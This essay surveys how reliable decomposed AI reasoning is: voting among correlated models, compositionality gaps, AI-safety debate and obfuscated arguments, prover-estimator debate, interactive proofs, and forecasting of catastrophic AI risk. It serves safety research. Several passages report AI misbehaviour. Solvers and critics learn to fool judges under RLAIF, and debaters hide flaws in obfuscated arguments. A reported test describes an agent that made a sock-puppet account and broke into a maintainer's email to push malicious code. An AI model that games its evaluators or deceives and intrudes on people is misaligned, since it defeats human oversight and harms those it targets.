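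Selecting models by how differently they generate answers seems to work a little better than selecting them by who made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen by how differently they generate answers gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten tests. The largest reduction, 4.3 wrong answers per 100, was on a very hard academic test, where the groups also gave slightly fewer right answers and left more questions undecided. On a test about common misconceptions, the reduction was only 0.18 per 100.

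### When the parts are right and the whole is wrong

Voting can correct individual steps, but the steps still have to be combined. The compositionality gap is the difference between how often a model answers all the parts of a question correctly when asked them separately and how often it answers the whole question correctly. Some researchers instead report how often a model gets the whole question wrong when it can answer all the parts. Press and colleagues used this second measure when they found a 40% failure rate on questions linking two facts.

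*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) also used the second measure. The gap fell from 72% to 39% between the smallest and largest versions of Meta's Llama 3, but it did not fall with the last large increase in size. Training models to reason helped more. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. For DeepSeek's models, reasoning reduced the gap only from 41% to 31%.

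The way a model learns to reason may matter too. *Composition Collapse* (2026) compared a model trained by rewarding correct answers with one trained to imitate reasoning written by such a model. It reports that the two recalled the individual facts about equally well but differed by 47 points in how often they failed to combine them.

The kind of question also matters. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions that need one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. In one, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and the model has to work out how many items go in a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical ones must be stored there. The answer is 5. Across 16 models, the models got both steps right in 80% of cases when they saw them separately, but got the whole question right in only 51%. The gap was as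 large for reasoning models as for the others, while people without special expertise showed no gap.

On two older tests, where both steps were arithmetic or both were factual, the same models had almost no gap. Alazraki and colleagues found signs that mixed questions are rare in training data. In the two models whose neurons they examined, a mixed question activated many of the neurons involved in the arithmetic step but few of those involved in the common-sense step, as if the models were processing it as pure calculation.

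This kind of gap supports delegation. The arithmetic subquestion already lists the items that belong in the cabinet. If a program asked the first subquestion, put its answer into the second and returned the result, these models should get close to 80% of the questions right. Just prompting a model to pose and answer its own subquestions in one context left a gap of 27 points.

Delegation helps less when combining the results is the hard part. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had a strong model divide 354 mathematics problems into intermediate results and a final step that combines them. They then tested six other models on each problem alone, with a list of the intermediate goals, and with both the goals and their correct answers. On 33 to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model could reach every intermediate result by itself but failed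 the full problem in all eight attempts under each of the three conditions. Removing likely grading errors lowered the range to 24 to 37%.

These percentages are higher than they would be for ordinary problems, because Wang and colleagues selected problems that a small model could not solve even though it could solve their parts. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, but it failed the full problem in all eight attempts even when given both answers. Another model solved the full problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

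A good split helped if it was specific to the problem. Without help, Qwen3-8B failed 38 problems from recent American mathematics competitions. It solved 45% of them when given the right list of goals, but only 13% when given a list for a different problem or a general instruction to break the problem down. In a small trial with ten programming problems, the share of successful attempts rose from 6.5% with no help to 41.2% with a list of goals and 88.8% with working code for each part. Combining pieces of working code seems much easier than combining intermediate results in mathematics, perhaps because the code specifies exactly how each piece fits with the rest.

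### Longer jobs

Agents working on realistic tasks can go back and fix a mistake, so their success need not follow the product rule. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten models with downloadable weights on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 attempts. The tasks ranged from under five minutes of work for a person to over two hours. Average success with the standard setup was:

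| Time a person would need | Success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% |

The effect of task length depended heavily on the type of work. On a score that gives partial credit, programming fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest, while document processing barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person most of an hour may require only four to eight actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for a programming task that takes a person as long. The number of actions that depend on one another probably predicts the risk of failure better than the time a person would need.

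Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than the product rule predicts, but this is true only of some weaker models. They treat a task of 30 minutes to 2 hours as roughly four short tasks in a row. One Qwen model succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the rule predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, for the longer ones, but it achieved only 22.2%. The same calculation for DeepSeek V3 predicts 74%, and it achieved 84.8%. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 also did better than predicted.

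Their explanation is also doubtful. They attribute the decline, which is steeper than the product rule predicts, to errors that are correlated across steps, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But at a given error rate per step, correlated errors leave more attempts free of errors, as in the example of two steps that fail together. The steeper decline suggests instead that error rates rise as a task goes on, or that the longer tasks contain harder steps.

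Another result, from a test with retail tasks, fits the idea that failures concentrate in particular places. GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt and succeeded in all eight attempts on 25% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. It must have nearly always succeeded on some tasks and nearly always failed on others, and repeated attempts help little with the tasks it nearly always fails.

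### How fine a split should be

MAKER's formula favours very small steps. If one call handles m steps, software can count votes only when whole sequences match, and the average number of calls needed for each useful vote is

1 / pᵐ⁻¹

With p at 0.99, this is 2.7 calls for sequences of 100 steps and about 23,000 for sequences of 1,000.

But the formula leaves out what a worker loses by seeing less. On the longer checkers puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make any number of moves in each call than when it could make only one. Starting from an easy position seemed to help it solve the hard ones. Every extra division also adds a message between workers, and most of o4-mini's errors in that puzzle occurred in the messages.

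Splitting a problem more finely does not always change the outcome. When Wang and colleagues used lists with four times as many intermediate goals, the longer lists had the same effect as the shorter ones on 85% of the problems.

It therefore makes sense to keep splitting a task until a worker usually gets each part right, but to keep two steps together when the second is likely to reveal an error in the first. The designer should look for the worst step as well as the average one, because an adversary who wants to plant an error will also look for the worst step.

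### When subanswers are judgements

Counting votes is simple when the answer is a move in a puzzle, but two good answers to "What are the main risks of laser eye surgery?" will almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues left such cases to later work. They suggest having a language model decide which answers mean the same thing, though this adds another judgement that can be wrong.

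Models can also choose their answers from a fixed list. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority vote matched that label 72.0% of the time, and the best single model matched it 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%.

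The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Here φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The proof in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) leads to the same conclusion, since with correlated errors the uncertainty in a vote never shrinks to zero, however many voters there are.

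Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost certainly have been right. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and in about half of those errors they labelled the pair a contradiction when people didn't. Voting can't remove a bias that all the models share. More sophisticated methods of weighting their votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when Kohli gave those methods the correct labels.

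An answer that combines several judgements can usually still be right despite small mistakes in them. But if the same model compares surgery with glasses on ten factors and rates surgery slightly too high on each, the errors add up instead of cancelling.

The reliability of the parts is also hard to measure. Human judges disagree too, as they did about the film reviews, so there may be no agreed answers to measure p against. Without them, a designer can't tell whether more votes will correct an error or confirm it. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that needs no correct answers. They ask models about a claim and its opposite separately, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers, depending on the set of claims. It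 can't detect the rest, because models that accept the false claim and reject the true one don't contradict themselves.

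## False arguments whose steps all look sound

Most of the errors described so far were honest mistakes. A model rewarded for convincing a judge is a harder case, because training pushes it towards whatever the judge will accept. It could learn to put an error where nobody is likely to find it.

### Two models and a judge

Debate brings in a second model to expose the first one's errors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to play a game in which two models take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. In the recursive version, one model splits its answer into subclaims and the other points to the weakest. The first model defends that subclaim by splitting it again, and this continues until they reach a small claim, which is the only one the judge checks.

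*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step, a call to a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up which version the program uses.

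Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with little time could settle questions through debate even when the full argument is far too long to read. But their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the flaw in a false argument.

### How the problem turned up

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on trials in which human debaters argued before human judges about physics problems too hard for the judges. Many judges recruited online paid little attention, so the researchers introduced a screening test. To pass, judges had to answer all five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

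The researchers repeatedly changed the rules of debate as dishonest debaters found new ways to win. When debaters dodged questions, a new format required them to commit to a set of claims. Debaters could also use an ambiguous phrase early on and later choose whichever meaning suited them. For models, the remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement, so the opponent could question the copy later. With people, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point could answer instead.

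An obfuscated argument supports a false claim with so many steps that a search will probably miss the few faulty ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are faulty. The honest debater can only reply that every step has a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano found no debate rule that stopped these arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they were studying.

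A debater can build one without knowing where the error will end up. In the version for formal logic, the debater wants to defend a false claim F and picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true. The debater then asserts two things:

- A
- A implies F

Of the two assertions, that A is true and that A implies the false conclusion, exactly one is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. If A is false, the first is false. Nobody can say which one to attack without knowing whether A is true. The debater then splits each assertion similarly, using new statements, which gives four claims, one of them false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, and each has about a one in a thousand chance of being the false one.

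### One false step among a thousand

Suppose a model generates an argument that a new kind of laser eye surgery is safe, and the argument depends on 1,000 subclaims all being true. One is false, and nobody knows which. A judge who checks 100 of them at random will find the false one 10% of the time. To find it 95% of the time, the judge would have to check 950.

Suppose a false argument has 1,000 steps that all look sound, and only one is flawed. In a debate the judge checks only one step, and an honest opponent who has to guess will pick the flawed step once in 1,000 debates on average. In the other 999, training rewards the model that gave the false answer. Ought's rule of rejecting a claim tree because of its least plausible step wouldn't help either, because no step looks implausible.

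The opponent may lose even with excellent grounds for rejecting the conclusion. RSA-2048 is a very large number that cryptographers use as a challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. An opponent who could reliably tell which half of the claim to attack could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, since the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The judge had no similar clue in the physics arguments that a flaw might be hard to find.

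One might tell the judge to reject every long argument that nobody can fully check. However, true claims can also have long arguments. Suppose a second model has an argument with 1,000 steps, all of them correct. A dishonest opponent can say just what the honest one said before, that there is a mistake somewhere but it is impossible to tell where. A judge who checks 100 steps will find nothing wrong with the true argument, and nine times in ten will find nothing wrong with the false one. If the judge began by thinking the two equally likely, 100 correct steps raise the probability that the argument is sound to only

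1 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%

The honest physics arguments had this problem. Two of them contained more than 20 claims each while still far from complete. To side with the honest debater on a claim at the bottom, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other argument is obfuscated. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work. A physicist who has worked on many similar problems may distrust an argument only because the approach feels likely to get messy. This feeling is hard to turn into steps a judge can check.

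Another commenter suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument at the start, so that each can quote the other's unsupported passages. This works if the argument is short enough. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a model's short computation can become impossibly long when the model has to spell out every step for a human judge.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. Suppose a safety claim rests on 1,000 subclaims and would be false only if at least 100 of them were wrong. Checking 30 subclaims at random would then expose a false claim about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believed many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

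Iterated amplification has the same weakness. A tree can split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer. People can't always distinguish such a tree from a good one with the right answer unless they unpack the whole tree.

### Betting on the subclaims

The main reply is prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed so that the honest side can win without finding the flaw. One model, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how probable things are. It starts with the prover's answer, and then in each round:

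1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. For instance, it can say that exactly one of them is false.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

At the end a human judges the last claim, and the prover earns

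s × (v − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, v is 1 if the human finds the claim true and 0 if not, and s is 1 if the prover said "too low" and −1 if it said "too high". The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to compare the estimator's probability for a claim with what its new probabilities for the subclaims imply, so inconsistent estimates cost it points.

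The arithmetic for the false safety claim is simplest if all 1,000 subclaims appear in one round. The estimator reports that exactly one is false and assigns each a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover picks one and claims that its probability is too low. It gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator doesn't have to locate the error, as long as it reports its uncertainty accurately.

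The same tactic works against an honest prover. If all 1,000 subclaims are true, a dishonest estimator can still insist that exactly one is false and give each a 99.9% probability of being true. The prover can then earn only 0.001 by showing that any one subclaim is true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the honest prover's argument to be stable. Suppose someone changes the answers to the subclaims at random, so that each has a chance of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

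chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

If a conclusion needs all 1,000 subclaims, ρ is 1,000, since an ε of only 0.001 can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. Arguments from many pieces of evidence have a much lower ρ. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

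They proved two things about a debate with d rounds. An honest prover with a ρ-stable argument, who can answer every subclaim in it, earns at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

on average, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to that amount times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin. This estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's. A prover therefore earns most by answering correctly, provided that it has stable arguments and faces a good enough estimator.

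The limit on dishonest provers holds even when their arguments are unstable. However, a prover with the right answer will lose if its only argument for that answer is unstable. Prover-estimator debate therefore can't distinguish a long, unstable proof from an obfuscated argument, and rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

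Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. Suppose each claim follows from a majority of five subclaims, all of them true, and the debate has four rounds. An opponent who guesses where to look would need about 5⁴ = 625 debates to find a single flaw. In this case ρ is 5/3, so prover-estimator debate should give a useful signal after on the order of (5/3)⁴, or about eight, debates. However, each subclaim in a round can multiply the estimator's work by about eight, which is a factor of about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so each claim can have only a few subclaims.

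The guarantees are averages over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular one. The main theorem in the paper's first version also contained an error, caused by its definition of stability. The definition above is the corrected one, from July 2026. A more practical problem is that the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Constructing it requires the true answers, which is impossible for a question whose answer is unknown. Ordinary training would have to find such an estimator some other way.

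### Training models to debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train models on prover-estimator debate from start to finish. They used small Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and questions about long reading passages. Stronger models judged the final claims.

The training failed. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and did not steadily improve. In a sample debate after training, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near one half, even though it was given the passage. The prover barely changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

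Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, and that small models are only part of the cause. Their evidence can't separate the two explanations, because the largest model they could train was still small and had only 120 rounds of training. They also used shallow trees and never planted a hidden flaw. The result shows that the method is hard to get working, but not whether a competent estimator would withstand obfuscation.

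A simpler kind of debate has done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition mathematics using RLAIF, in which a model supplies the feedback. Here a weaker model acted as the judge. When the solver trained alone, it learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer, which matters when nobody has the correct answers needed to tell when to stop training.

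The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that the critic still used bold type and capital letters and declared that solutions contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They accept some dishonesty from the critic because they keep only the solver's first answer after training, but they worry that a word limit could also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

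In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with a single model advising the judge on code, logic and mathematics. Debate led to better verdicts only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

These results are encouraging for the general idea of training a model against an opponent, but they do not show that prover-estimator debate works. The DeepMind critic assigned no probabilities, the judge saw the whole solution, and nobody split the solution into a tree.

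### Checks with a known chance of failure

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), propose a method in which one person questions one model, with no opponent, and accepts the model's claim only after it passes enough checks. A check counts only if there is a known limit on how often a false claim would pass it, however cleverly the model answers. The person can also ask for explanations, but these add no evidence.

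Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has to be in two places at once. The organiser then draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and the organiser carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least c, a schedule with a conflict passes with a probability of at most

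q = 1 − c/J

A running score starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q. A single failure ends the review with a rejection. The organiser accepts the schedule once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the maximum risk the organiser will tolerate of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues proved that this rule keeps the risk at or below δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

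With 100 requirements, c at 0.9 and δ at 5%, the organiser needs 332 passes in a row. Each check is another chance for a true claim to fail, because the model may cite the wrong record or the organiser may misread the right one. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is at most 0.9³³², which is practically zero. The real chance could be much higher, because a botched check may still pass.

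The method saves no work in the example of 1,000 subclaims with one error. Even someone who never made a mistake would need nearly 3,000 random checks to reduce the risk of accepting the false claim to 5%, while reading every subclaim once would take only 1,000. The method does show that 100 passed checks are weak evidence for the claim.

Checking works much better when one small check can detect an error anywhere in the answer. For instance, someone checking the product of two large grids of numbers can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In an example with assumed error rates, doing this five times limits the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, while redoing the whole multiplication by hand limits it to 6.2%, because people are more likely to make a mistake in a long calculation.

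This assumes that the claim is definitely true or false and that someone can justify the limits on error. The limit on human mistakes has to hold even if the model gives accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check. An average success rate from a group of volunteers would not establish this, and Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method with people. The method would not settle whether eye surgery is worth the risk, because nobody can write a complete list of requirements for a good decision.

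They did run simulations in which one model questioned another, but without the prescribed checks or scoring rule. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On a much harder academic test, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Plausible-sounding challenges may therefore be useless when the questioner can't check the answers.

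### Persuasive answers without a deceiver

Persuasive errors can also spread through a tree when everyone in it means well. John Wentworth, who doubts that people can break most intellectual problems into parts, imagined someone far down the tree who ignores the subquestion and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is gripping enough, the next person up passes it on, whether or not it is true.

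In Ought's thought experiment, 10,000 helpers work at the bottom of the tree. If one in 1,000 sends a false argument that looks sound, there will be about ten, and the people above will pass on the ones they find most convincing. A larger tree produces more of these arguments and selects among them more times, so those that reach the top could be extremely persuasive. This can happen even when everyone means well. Wentworth also expected people to leave out evidence against their own answers by reflex, which would help those answers spread. A careful reader could check an argument by asking another subquestion, but the answer would come from the same kind of tree and could be misleading too.

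Another participant in the discussion replied that such trees are vulnerable mainly because so little in them is tested by experiment. People in a laboratory could consult a tree and test many of its subanswers while they worked, which would expose a persuasive claim early if it predicted the wrong result. Wentworth agreed that experiments would make the idea much more promising, but expected people to avoid or hide tests that might prove them wrong. It would probably help if someone other than the answerer chose the tests.

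Rohin Shah thought this kind of selection could be a major problem, but saw no strong evidence from real organisations that it alone makes teams useless. Both sides relied on intuition and work experience, since neither had an experiment that measured how persuasive errors spread through a tree. Experiments can protect only the parts of a tree that make testable predictions.

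## Why questions about catastrophic risk are hard to answer well

A catastrophic-risk question asks how likely it is that some event will kill a large share of humanity or leave it unable to recover. Two examples are whether there will be a nuclear war this century and whether deploying a particular AI system would risk a disaster. The first covers the whole world over many decades, while the second is about one decision that a company may have to make within weeks. Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether there will be a nuclear war this century. As with many open-ended questions, the outcome comes too late to grade the answer, and grading is even harder because disasters are rare.

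### Forecasts that nobody can score

Disasters happen too rarely for people to check forecasts of them by counting outcomes, as they can with weather forecasts. If it rains on about 20 of every 100 days to which a forecaster gave a 20% chance of rain, those forecasts are reliable.

Suppose two people assess 20 unrelated, dangerous laboratory projects. One gives each project a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the other gives each 5%. All 20 finish without incident. If the 1% estimate is right, the chance of this is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the 5% estimate is right, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The record favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 2.3, and it would take 73 uneventful projects in a row to favour it by 20 to 1.

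The history of nuclear weapons also gives only weak evidence about the risk of nuclear war. A 1% risk each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century, while a 0.1% risk adds up to about 10%. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but 80 years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. Near misses add some evidence, but someone has to judge how close each one came to nuclear war.

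Forecasts of human extinction can be tested against only one case. If one forecaster puts the chance by 2100 at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%, survival is only about 1.25 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Ought assumed experts who care only about their score, and such an expert could call the risk of every catastrophe negligible with almost no chance of being penalised for a mistake.

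Companies release AI systems often enough to build up a longer record, but each new system can do things that earlier ones couldn't. Even 20 safe releases are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

### The same percentage for different events

In the autumn of 2026, two prominent AI safety researchers each estimated a risk at about 10%, but they were estimating different things. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger spoke after a colleague had resigned over the danger, and that he considered the current risk low.

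Christiano told Patel in November that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a lecture from that month in which Christiano defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover need not kill everyone.

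Christiano's figure also depends on what developers do. He told Patel that it would be significantly higher than 10% if they moved at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the risk near 50% over three years if AI companies took no proactive steps. A steady 10% a year would come to only 27% over the same period. Either the risk grows from year to year or the lack of precautions makes a large difference, and the two figures alone don't show which. Answers to a survey about "the risk from AI" can't be compared unless the survey specifies the event, the period and the precautions.

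The wording of a question about a decision can also change what it measures. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes conditional questions from causal ones. The answer to the conditional question of whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win the next election could be yes because a bad economy helps them win, even if their victory does the economy no harm. Similarly, war may be more likely in years when a country builds more missiles because countries build missiles when they expect a war.

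The same confusion can make an AI system look safer than it is. Suppose a company deploys only systems that have done well in tests. Disasters will be rare among the systems it deploys, so a forecaster can correctly answer that a disaster is unlikely if the company deploys a particular system. But the company needs to know how much risk it would add by deploying that system rather than holding it back. A forecaster can get closer to that by also estimating what happens under each combination of other relevant facts, such as whether the tests went well. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to assess one by one.

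### Experts who disagree and stay apart

Experts disagreed about catastrophic risks before the debate about AI began. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts held fundamentally different views on how the Cold War was going and where it would lead. Tetlock wondered what "expert" could mean if they differed so much.

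Tetlock later worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts about near-term events. The participants estimated the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, AI and other sources, discussed their reasons and revised their estimates over four stages.

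Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament in which the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The organisers had offered prizes for accuracy and hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree, but the groups did not.

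Perhaps the participants hadn't talked for long enough, or hadn't understood each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these explanations in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

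The question was whether AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, beginning before 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to outside events, saying that policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

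Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both also expected powerful AI, with the median participant in each group giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

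The researchers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Based on how far each side expected to move once it knew the answer, the gap between a typical pair of participants would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The answer could still matter a lot to one person. For example, a sceptic who starts at 1% might go up to 3.4% if the evaluator found such abilities and down to 0.4% if it didn't.

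Most of the remaining gap between the two groups seems to come from their starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species, such as humans, arrived, it had often wiped out less intelligent ones. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind among trusted peers would signal new information. But it also means that 11 opinions in a group provide less evidence than 11 independent ones.

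The disagreement nearly disappeared when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included a large fall in population or very low well-being as bad outcomes. The sceptics' median was then 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Because both the period and the outcomes changed, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Timing clearly mattered, though, since the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

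These results don't show how common either view is, because the researchers chose people who disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped find the worried participants. The estimates also date from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

### Answers from interested parties

The people who know an AI system best often work for the company that wants to sell it. In November 2026 Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in a public share sale that valued it at $1.5 trillion, although it had warned of existential threats from AI. The company's critics also have a position to defend. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports both the sale and the warning in a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which had led a public statement criticising Anthropic the day before the sale.

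A stake in the answer doesn't make the answer wrong. A company's sales staff would be unlikely to publicise Hubinger's estimate. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, said he was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano argued that AI companies should pause work on better training methods until they can keep thieves from taking the results. That advice would cost OpenAI money, which is a reason to think he is sincere. But sincere people can be wrong about probabilities, and researchers who have spent years studying a danger may overestimate it.

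The asker could also question the AI system being considered for release. Training rewards models for answers that people approve of, and an asker deciding on a release is likely to approve of reassurance. Models have also misled people to get a task done. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports an example that Christiano gave from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the project's maintainer obstructed it, the agent created a second identity as an ordinary user to make the request look reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

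Even a single case means that an asker can't rely on a model's honesty when the model's task depends on getting a yes, though it doesn't show how often models would lie about their own safety.

### Whether a record on nearer questions can stand in

If nobody can score a forecast about 2100, people might trust the forecasters who have done best on questions that have already been settled. Rosenberg and colleagues raised this possibility but left it open. Part of the forecasters' record on such questions is now available.

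In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

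The largest forecasting error was also in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Problems, famous open questions that each carry a $1 million prize, in about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

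Other forecasts were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on a hacking test, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on economic growth and employment so far.

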